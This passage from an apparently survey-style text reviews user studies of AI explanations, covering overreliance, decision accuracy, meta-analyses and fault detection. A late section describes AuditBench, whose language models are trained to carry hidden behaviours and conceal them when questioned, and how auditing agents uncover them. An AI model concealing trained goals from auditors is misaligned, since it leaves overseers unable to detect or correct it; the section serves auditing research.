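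The effect on ratings looks real, but nobody tested what the participants had learned. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have created an illusion of understanding. They found that the rise in trust was closely associated with the rise in self-rated understanding, but this doesn't rule out an illusion, because both measures are self-reports from the same people. Someone who liked the text might have given higher ratings on both.

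The text could also have raised trust without improving understanding. GPT-5.6 Sol had instructions to include any relevant improvements in accuracy, so the text beside a heatmap of a faulty circuit board mentioned that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This gives people a reason to trust the system but does not help them understand why it rejected that board. People also spent only about 5% longer on the pages with text, a difference that was not statistically significant, so some may have skimmed the text.

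Preference-based benchmarks have a similar weakness. Kazmierczak and colleagues collected human judgements of explanations for image models and used them to build an automatic score that predicts which explanations people will prefer. The score makes it easy to compare very different kinds of explanation, and they propose using it to develop new methods. But human ratings measure plausibility, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, so a method developed to raise this score could become more convincing without becoming more faithful or more useful for prediction.

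### Correcting misreadings through dialogue

One remedy for people misreading explanations without noticing is to tell them when they do. The interviews by Xuan and colleagues suggest why neither extra explanations nor an ordinary chatbot reliably corrected such mistakes. When participants saw three explanations side by side, many relied on the one they found most intuitive and used the others to confirm what they already believed. One participant misread a curve as a ranking of features, then took a feature attribution that seemed to agree as proof that curves should be read that way.

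The ordinary chatbot gave people the right explanation for their question but never told them why the first explanation could not answer it. Xuan and colleagues therefore applied a finding from research on learning that people give up a misconception more readily when they read that it is wrong, why it is wrong and what the correct alternative is.

The chatbot Explanation Navigator compares each question with a list of what the current explanation can and cannot show. For example, a user might look at a curve of how an applicant's score would change with income and ask whether income is the most important feature. The chatbot explains that the curve only shows the effect of changing income while everything else stays the same. It then displays a feature attribution, which can answer the question. A language model handles the conversation, but separate programs calculate the explanations,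 so the language model does not invent their values.

In the online study, each of the 316 participants saw either SHAP scores or curves of this kind for two credit applicants. One group had no chatbot, another had a version that only pointed out what the explanation could not show, and a third had the full version. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The explanation contained the answers to only four of the questions, and the right response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

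| Help during practice | SHAP: unanswerable questions recognised | Curves: unanswerable questions recognised | SHAP: all questions | Curves: all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 16.4% | 49.3% | 40.1% |
| Chatbot points out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% | 61.5% | 49.2% |
| Full Explanation Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% | 76.0% | 72.0% |

These gains are much larger than in most of the simulation studies. Users of the full chatbot also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, by about 13 points for both SHAP and the curves, so a habit of choosing "cannot tell" when unsure, which the many warnings might have encouraged, does not explain the result. Extra practice could explain part of their advantage over the group without a chatbot, but not easily their advantage over the group with the simpler chatbot, which spent nearly as long on the study.

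The test favoured the chatbot in other ways. The chatbot's list of limits included common mistakes from the interviews, and the test covered the same kinds of mistake. Participants also took the test immediately after practice, so the study does not show how long the benefit lasts. The test mainly measured whether people understood the explanation, and someone can know exactly what a SHAP chart leaves out and still be unable to predict the model's output.

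Despite the large gains, people who used the full chatbot did not rate the explanations as significantly easier to understand. With SHAP, people whose chatbot only pointed out limits understood the explanation better than people with no chatbot but rated it as less detailed, so a designer who relied on that rating would have removed the warnings.

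## Testing whether people make better decisions

People who understand a model may still use it badly. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see the model's formula corrected fewer of its worst mistakes. So researchers also test decisions directly. They give people a task with right answers, let a model advise them, and count how often they decide correctly.

### Separating the explanation from the advice

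The standard experiment has three groups. The first works alone, the second sees the model's advice, and the third sees the advice with an explanation. Researchers can isolate the explanation's effect by comparing the third group with the second, because a comparison with the first would also include the effect of the advice.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) used this design in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. They showed 102 people photographs of 24 meals and asked whether each meal's fat content was above a certain percentage.

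| Group | People | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 18 | 46% |
| With advice | 19 | 68% |
| With advice and an explanation | 65 | 74% |

The advice raised accuracy by 22 percentage points, and the explanations added another 6, which was statistically significant. Without the advice-only group, the whole 28-point gain would have seemed to come from the explanations. The simulated AI was right about 75% of the meals, so people with explanations still did no better than if they had accepted all of its answers.

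*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found the same limit in earlier studies. In one, people trying to spot deceptive reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with a model's help, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. When a model is much better than the person, anything that makes the person accept more of its advice will raise accuracy, even if the person has learned nothing about when the model is wrong. Bansal and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should aim for complementary performance, where a person and a model together do better than either alone.

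### Appropriate reliance and overreliance

A person relies on a model appropriately by accepting its output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Suppose a loan officer makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with the help of a model that gets 80 of them right. The table shows what might happen if the lender adds explanations that make the officer more willing to agree with the model.

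| Officer's response | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice (appropriate) | 64 | 72 |
| Rejects right advice (underreliance) | 16 | 8 |
| Rejects wrong advice (appropriate) | 12 | 6 |
| Accepts wrong advice (overreliance) | 8 | 14 |
| **Right decisions** | **76** | **78** |

Accuracy rises by two points, even though the officer now accepts 70% of the wrong advice instead of 40%. If the model were right only half the time and the officer accepted the same shares of right and wrong advice, the explanations would lower accuracy from 70% to 60%. Researchers therefore need to report results for right and wrong advice separately.

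These counts also include cases where the advice made no difference, so an officer who would have made the right decision anyway gets credit for accepting correct advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that about half used a stricter approach. It uses only cases where the person and the model initially disagreed and one of them was right. It then measures how often people switch to correct advice after a wrong first answer, and how often they keep a correct first answer when the advice is wrong. Researchers must therefore have people decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards, as 20 of the 22 studies did.

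### Explanations when people and the model are equally good

Bansal and colleagues gave people a model about as accurate as they were, so that always agreeing with it would not help much. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, or answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. The model was right 84% of the time on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. Each group had about 100 people, who could earn a bonus for high accuracy, but not by following the model every time.

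The comparison group saw the model's advice and its confidence. This is a demanding baseline because people can already use the confidence to judge when to be sceptical. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% with advice and confidence. Adding LIME highlights for the model's answer gave 88%, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either. On all three tasks, people working with the model did better than either alone without needing explanations.

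The small overall effect combined two larger ones. Explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions it made them less accurate when the model was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations instead improved accuracy on the model's mistakes by 5%. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and participants saw the right answer after each review. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people noticed the obvious errors and learned to rely on the model less.

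Better-written explanations did not solve the problem. For the logic questions, one of the researchers shortened explanations from an exam preparation book and wrote similar arguments for the wrong options. These texts contained no information about how the model had chosen its answer, yet they made people more likely to accept that answer.

Bansal and colleagues also tried "adaptive" explanations, which also explained the second most likely answer when the model's confidence was low. People agreed with the model less often in those cases, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their accuracy did not improve significantly.

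### Prediction tests can favour the wrong explanation

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether the easier methods from the previous section would have identified the better explanation for the meals task. They compared an explanation that showed four photographs of meals the AI classed as similar with one that listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. A separate group of 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide, while people in the main experiment made their own decisions.

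| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at predicting the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people making decisions | 37% | 63% |
| Decision accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Accuracy did not differ in the prediction test, but among people making decisions, those who saw similar meals were much better at catching the AI's mistakes. Decision-makers still preferred the AI that listed ingredients and trusted it more. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people predicting an AI's output have to study its explanations, whereas people making decisions can ignore them. The experiment shows that prediction tests and ratings can mislead, but it doesn't show how often, because it used only one task and a simulated AI.

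### Making people think first

If people skip explanations, a designer can try to make them pay attention. Interventions that interrupt quick judgements are called cognitive forcing functions, and doctors already use some, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three with 199 people, who had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a meal with a similar-tasting one:

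- **Decide first:** people chose an answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and explanation and could change their mind.
- **Wait:** the suggestion and explanation appeared after 30 seconds.
- **On request:** people saw the suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button.

Together, these designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, but people still accepted some wrong suggestions in cases where they would have done better alone. People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, so a lender that used such a design might help its most careful officers more than the others.

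No group saw advice without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations helped. Waiting 30 seconds might have worked just as well with the suggestion alone. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports that cognitive forcing reduced people's reliance on the AI's correct answers as well as its wrong ones.

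Most of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review also measured reliance by asking people to decide before seeing the AI's advice. These studies may therefore underestimate overreliance among people who see the advice straight away, as most users of AI do.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is partly a sensible choice. A person can accept the advice, solve the problem alone, or use the explanation to check the advice. Each option has benefits, such as a better chance of a reward, and costs, such as effort. A simple version of this idea is

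value = chance of being right × reward − effort

Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, and anyone who solves the problem or checks the explanation is right 95% of the time. A correct answer earns 10 points, and effort is subtracted from the score. Accepting the advice takes no effort. Solving an easy problem takes 1 point of effort and a hard one 5, while checking a clear explanation takes 1 and a difficult one 4.

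| Situation | Accept | Solve alone | Check explanation | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, clear explanation | 8 | 8.5 | 8.5 | Solve or check |
| Hard problem, clear explanation | 8 | 4.5 | 8.5 | Check |
| Hard problem, difficult explanation | 8 | 4.5 | 5.5 | Accept |
| The same, with three times the reward | 24 | 23.5 | 24.5 | Check |

In this example, a clear explanation reduces overreliance only on the hard problem, because people would solve the easy one without it. A difficult explanation helps only when the reward is large enough.

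In five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations made no difference to overreliance, meaning how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers. On harder mazes, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer. Overreliance fell more when the explanations were easier to understand, and it also fell when right answers earned more money. In the last study, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand or came with harder mazes.

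This would explain why many earlier experiments found no benefit. In a reading test, for example, working through an AI's written explanation can take as much effort as reading the passage. The maze results are good evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance, but mazes are an unusually favourable case, because anyone can see whether a route drawn to the exit crosses a wall.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations are useful for decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the model's answer, and that in most tasks no kind of explanation makes the answer easy to verify. For example, an explanation of a lending model's prediction might help a loan officer confirm that an applicant's debts are high, but nothing in the file can confirm that the applicant will fail to repay.

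On this view, an explanation can help someone make a decision without being faithful, as in the earlier example of a doctor who checks a model's list of symptoms against the patient's record. But Fok's "only" seems too strong. An officer who learns that a model refused an applicant because of a typing error in the file has good reason to distrust the refusal, even without knowing whether the applicant would repay. The explanation must be faithful for this use.

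The definition of appropriate reliance also matters when nobody can verify an answer. Fok distinguishes outcome-graded from strategy-graded reliance. Suppose a model predicts defaults much better than the loan officer does, and the officer follows its advice to approve a loan that the borrower never repays. This was overreliance if graded by the outcome, but it was a reasonable strategy because the officer had no way of knowing that this prediction was wrong.

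### The average effect is small

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 33 studies of classification tasks. Each standardised effect size below is the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate.

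| Advice with explanations compared with | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone (4,589 people) | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice alone (7,706 people) | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Advice alone, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Advice alone, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the advice. In Bansal and colleagues' beer-review experiment, where accuracy had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would raise accuracy by about half a point. Only four of the 33 studies had a high risk of bias from weaknesses such as unclear randomisation, excluding participants after the experiment began, or selective reporting. Without those four, the estimate falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, so the better studies are compatible with no average benefit.

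Explanations could still affect decisions even though the average effect is near zero. Haag measured only accuracy, so a study in which explanations improved decisions when the advice was right and worsened them when it was wrong would show little effect. Results also varied between studies, mostly because of a few unusual ones. The estimate was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences were not statistically significant. The intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide enough to include modest benefits or harms.

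In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a broader meta-analysis of 74 studies, with tasks such as predicting house prices and writing code. They compared people working with AI to either the people or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. On average the people working with AI did worse, and explanations did not change this. This comparison differs from Haag's. Explanations could improve people's decisions considerably and still leave those decisions less accurate than the AI's.

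In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 74 studies and argue that most gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Studies typically had one session and no practice, with a median of 30 cases. Only 10 of the 74 told participants whether their decisions were right. The table compares people using AI with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, in studies where the AI gave explanations.

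| Studies with explanations | Number of results | Effect size | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The two differed by 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

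That is plausible, but none of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. The studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. A positive figure in the first row also may not be due to the explanations. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, participants got feedback after every item, and those who saw explanations did better than both the model and people working alone, but so did those who saw only the model's advice and confidence.

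### Explanations written by language models

Most of the pooled studies used older kinds of explanation, such as highlighted words. A language model can instead write an argument that a reader may be able to check step by step. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the benefit depended heavily on the task.

In the first experiment, 27 people tried to find the missing picture in visual patterns. They answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either a heatmap or a text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, with the explanation. Confidence rose only at the last step, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. In a second experiment with 100 people, explanations again added no significant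 benefit on these puzzles.

The results were very different for 80 people, 20 per group, who answered LSAT questions with advice from ChatGPT-5. The researchers arranged for the AI to be right on 60% of the questions.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
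| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People with ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires, and were more accurate than the AI alone. The gain of 24 points over the bare answer is far larger than the average in Haag's analysis. The result fits the verification account, since readers can compare a written argument with the text of a logic question more easily than they can match a description to a visual pattern. But even in the best group, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. The groups were also small and answered only ten questions each, so other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on a gain this large.

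*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied a harder situation, in which people mostly could not check the answer. The researchers recruited 125 high school graduates and showed each one eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from India's highly competitive engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek R1 had answered half of the problems correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned a small bonus for each correct judgement.

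Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only R1's answer. Each of the others also saw either R1's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments after R1 had answered, so they were not accounts of R1's reasoning. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

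| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

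In Palod and colleagues' study, false trust was highest in the group shown only the answer, and all four kinds of explanation lowered it. These figures do not support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with showing only the answer, and that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They attribute the high false trust in the answer-only group to its members' limited knowledge of the subjects, but they assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups should have had the same limitation.

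People who saw summaries also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. Those who saw reasoning traces accepted many more right answers and about the same share of wrong ones, and their overall accuracy equalled that of the two-sided group. Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers, by about 4 points.

According to the paper, two-sided arguments help most when people are not confident that they can solve a problem. This was true of people who thought they might solve it with more time. But among people who said they could not solve it at all, those given reasoning traces did slightly better, with 58.9% accuracy and 43.9% false trust, compared with 56.7% and 45.9% for those given two-sided arguments.

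The explanations that people found most helpful did not help them most. In 83.0% of cases, participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said the same of the reasoning trace in 56.5% of cases, although only the trace came from the model that had produced the answer.

All these differences are uncertain. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so a gap between two groups could be off by about 14 percentage points. The error could be larger because each person made several of the judgements. The two-sided arguments lowered acceptance of wrong answers by only 7 points compared with no explanation, and the main text includes no significance tests. It is still reasonable to test two-sided arguments further, since they give people a specific reason to doubt a wrong answer. A study with four wrong answers per person would need at least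 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 7 points.

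## Using explanations to find a model's faults

Developers and auditors often want explanations so they can judge the model itself, not just one of its answers. They want to know whether it relies on something it shouldn't, as the X-ray network relied on the word "portable". Accuracy tests can miss such a fault. As *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out, test data often contain the same misleading cues as the training data, so a model that relies on them scores well on both. Researchers call this reliance on misleading cues the Clever Hans effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes the horse Hans, who seemed to understand human language but was responding to the questioner's facial expressions.

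### A tag on photographs of horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep network with an older kind of image classifier. Both recognised horses accurately on a standard test. The researchers made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a model's output among its inputs by working backwards through the layers. The deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's highlighted the lower left corner of the photograph, where a tag gave the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, but nobody had noticed this in the collection of 9,963 images.

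The researchers then cut the tag out of the photographs, which greatly weakened the older model's "horse" output but left the deep network's almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

This fault was unusually easy to see. The tag was in the photographs the researchers examined, it occupied one small area, and anyone can tell it has nothing to do with horses. The deep network had a less obvious fault, which the researchers missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. The network accepts only square images, so software fills in the borders of images with other shapes. On photographs of aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered this only with a program that groups similar heatmaps for a person to inspect. Changing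 how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's output.

More recent methods automate more of the search. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) extract the parts of recordings that explain a classifier's decisions. Audio-language models describe these parts in words, and another language model searches for recurring descriptions. In tests on data with known misleading correlations, the method revealed that one classifier used laughter to predict applause.

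### Faults that researchers planted

Published successes don't show how often explanations miss a fault, because undiscovered faults go unreported. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) therefore planted faults and tested 15 attribution methods on them.

Researchers trained one network on photographs in which every bird had a sky background and every dog a bamboo forest. It classified the empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, and its heatmaps highlighted the background. They trained another network with the labels swapped on 10% of its photographs. The heatmap for a mislabelled photograph looked much like the one from a network trained with the correct label (similarity 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical). This makes sense because a heatmap shows location, and a dog labelled "bird" is still in the same place.

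The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. The table gives their median ratings for three of the models.

| Heatmap | Sound model | Relied on backgrounds | Trained on wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
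| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

People rejected the model with wrong labels most firmly, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. With two of the three methods, they also rated the background model well below the sound one. Some participants still recommended the background model, even though most said its heatmaps did not highlight what they expected.

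### Cues that nobody suspects

In a later paper, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations can reveal a cue that the user does not already suspect. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in X-rays and photographs of dogs, always in images of one class. They then measured each model's reliance on the cue:

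spurious score = share of other images that the model moves to that class when the cue is added

The score is based only on images that lack the cue and that the model had put in a different class. If an engineer pastes the tag onto 100 such X-rays and the model moves 90 of them to the class "before puberty", the score is 0.9. The researchers considered a model faulty if it scored above 0.85 and normal if it scored below 0.1.

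When a faulty model received an image with the tag, the heatmaps highlighted the tag. Heatmaps for images without the tag cannot highlight it, so an engineer who examines only those images may never think of tags. Heatmaps did not reliably reveal the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there. TCAV, the concept method described earlier, detected the tag and the stripes when someone tested them as concepts, but it did not detect the blur.

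Heatmaps also made normal models look faulty. The table shows how closely each heatmap of a tagged image resembled an ideal one that highlights only the tag. A useful method should give high values for faulty models and low values for normal ones.

| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty model | Hand X-rays, normal model | Dogs, faulty model | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
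| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dogs, the values for the two models are almost the same, so an engineer who saw a highlighted tag could not conclude that the model relied on it. *Feature salience* (2026), which includes experiments with watermarks, suggests that this is because explanations depend more on how much a feature stands out than on how informative it is for the task.

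*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues after all, based on how they differ between faulty and normal models. Adebayo and colleagues' results do not rule this out. On hand X-rays without the tag, they found that heatmaps from the faulty and normal models had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, a level they class as weak. But an engineer usually has no normal version of the model for comparison, and a difference between heatmaps would not identify the cue.

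In 2022 the researchers also ran a larger study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. People who saw no explanations gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 out of 5. Without a warning about possible cues, people who saw SmoothGrad, TCAV or influential training examples gave it a median of 3, so the explanations made them more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the model. With a warning, the median fell to 2 for TCAV and stayed at 3 for the other two.

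An engineer who already suspects that a model relies on a tag in its images doesn't need a heatmap, because pasting the tag onto other images is a more direct test. Explanations are therefore most valuable for suggesting what to test, but they are also least reliable for this purpose. Examining many varied images improves the chance that one of them contains the cue the model relies on. False alarms matter less to an engineer who can edit the input and run the model again, but many users can't do that.

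### Clinicians and biased models

Doctors usually see one patient's heatmap and have to decide what to do. In a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether seeing the heatmap is enough to protect them from a biased model. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

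Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed with advice from a standard model and from deliberately biased ones.

| Model | Change without heatmaps | Change with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Heatmaps recovered only about 2.3 of the points lost to the biased models (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The study therefore found no clear benefit, though the interval includes a recovery of more than half of the loss.

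The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heatmaps contained clear warning signs, highlighting features outside the lungs such as low bone density. To recognise the fault, a clinician had to notice this, realise that bone density indicates age, and conclude that the model was using age in place of signs of pneumonia. The clinicians also could not test this by running the model on an altered X-ray. A hospital's technical staff could run this test before anyone uses the model, which seems a better safeguard than expecting doctors to spot the fault during a diagnosis.

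### Fraud analysts

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) tested explanations on professionals doing their normal task. Three fraud analysts reviewed past transactions from an online retailer. Each transaction had been hard for the retailer's model to classify or had been flagged by the retailer's rules. The analysts could approve a transaction, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. The model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

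The main measure was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. With the values the researchers chose, approving a fraudulent $100 purchase cost $300 and blocking a genuine one cost $80. Each condition had 500 transactions. As a control, some explanations listed random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Accuracy | Fraud caught |
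|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Data and model score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

The model's score made the analysts much faster. Adding real explanations slowed them down again without significantly improving any measure of their decisions, and fake explanations did about as well as real ones. Analysts had the highest accuracy with LIME but also lost the most revenue, which is possible because a missed fraud and a blocked sale count equally in accuracy. These differences in accuracy and revenue could be due to chance. Analysts were still sure of their decisions 36% of the time with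 LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), an earlier experiment with the same analysts, seemed to show that explanations improved accuracy. But half of the transactions were fraudulent, instead of the realistic 15%, and the researchers ignored the cost of each mistake. The later design is more convincing, but it still had only three analysts. They saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results, particularly for the fake explanations, which came last.

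### Matching papers to reviewers

Scientific journals and conferences use models to suggest reviewers for each paper. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied a simpler version of this task with 271 online workers instead of real editors. The workers read a summary and chose which of three news articles it described, with the help of a model's similarity score for each article. On the hard questions, the articles covered the same topic and the model was right only a third of the time, no better than guessing.

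| Help on hard questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Similarity scores only | 46.6% |
| Scores and SHAP highlights | 35.2% |
| Scores and automatic summary highlights | 36.7% |
| Scores and sentences similar to the summary | 58.6% |

SHAP highlights made people significantly worse at choosing the right article. They show which words affected the model's score, which was a poor guide on these questions. In one example about a volcano, only the right article mentioned rising rivers, but SHAP did not clearly highlight that passage. The most successful highlights, which did not explain the model, marked the sentences in each article closest in meaning to those in the summary, so people could check the match themselves. Most people in every group with highlights said the highlights were helpful.

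Chen and Talwalkar (2023), who worked on both projects, conclude in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* that existing explanation methods are not useful for decision-making and that researchers should build tools for particular tasks. Two studies of feature attribution are not enough to support the first conclusion, especially given the better results for written explanations of logic questions in the previous section. The matching experiment supports the second conclusion well, though nobody has yet shown that the sentence highlights help real editors.

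### Looking for faults in language models

A language model's fault may be a tendency that appears only in certain conversations, so an explanation may have no single cue to highlight. *AuditBench* (2026) tests how well auditors can find such faults. It contains 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a geopolitical loyalty, and not to reveal it when asked. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools.

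The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Tools that read the model's internal activity sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only needed inputs and outputs. This is a reason for an auditor with limited time to try many prompts before interpreting activations, although the audits with natural language autoencoders described earlier show that internal access can also help.

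A planted behaviour is useful for testing only if the model has it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only seven passed, so an auditor who found nothing in one of the other six might have had very little to find. Karvonen and colleagues add that it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours would help equally with ones that arise naturally.

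### From an explanation to a repair

In their 2026 position paper, Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanations rarely influence real workflows, because people often generate and then discard them. In their survey, 38% of respondents had trouble fitting explanations into their work, and 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality. But 44% said explanations had helped significantly, and another 32% said moderately. The survey therefore only partly supports their claim, though people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond.

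One way to settle this would be to record what people do after seeing an explanation. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) counts an action only if the person would not have taken it without the explanation. By that standard, the explanations in a prototype for scheduling nurses' shifts had little effect. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that experts looked at the explanations and valued them, but accepted about as much of the AI's advice as they did without them.

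Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to give less priority to inventing methods. They had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from leading machine-learning conferences, and found that 77% proposed a new method while only 11% included a user study. Their checklist asks whether a paper:

- defines precisely what its explanations are for
- makes claims that an experiment could refute
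- tests faithfulness in a way that fits the purpose
- describes a concrete use
- evaluates the explanations with people in the intended setting

They consider the objection that useful methods may come before theory, as they did in deep learning. They reply that deep learning had a clear sign of progress, because its predictions kept improving, and that explanation research has no equivalent.

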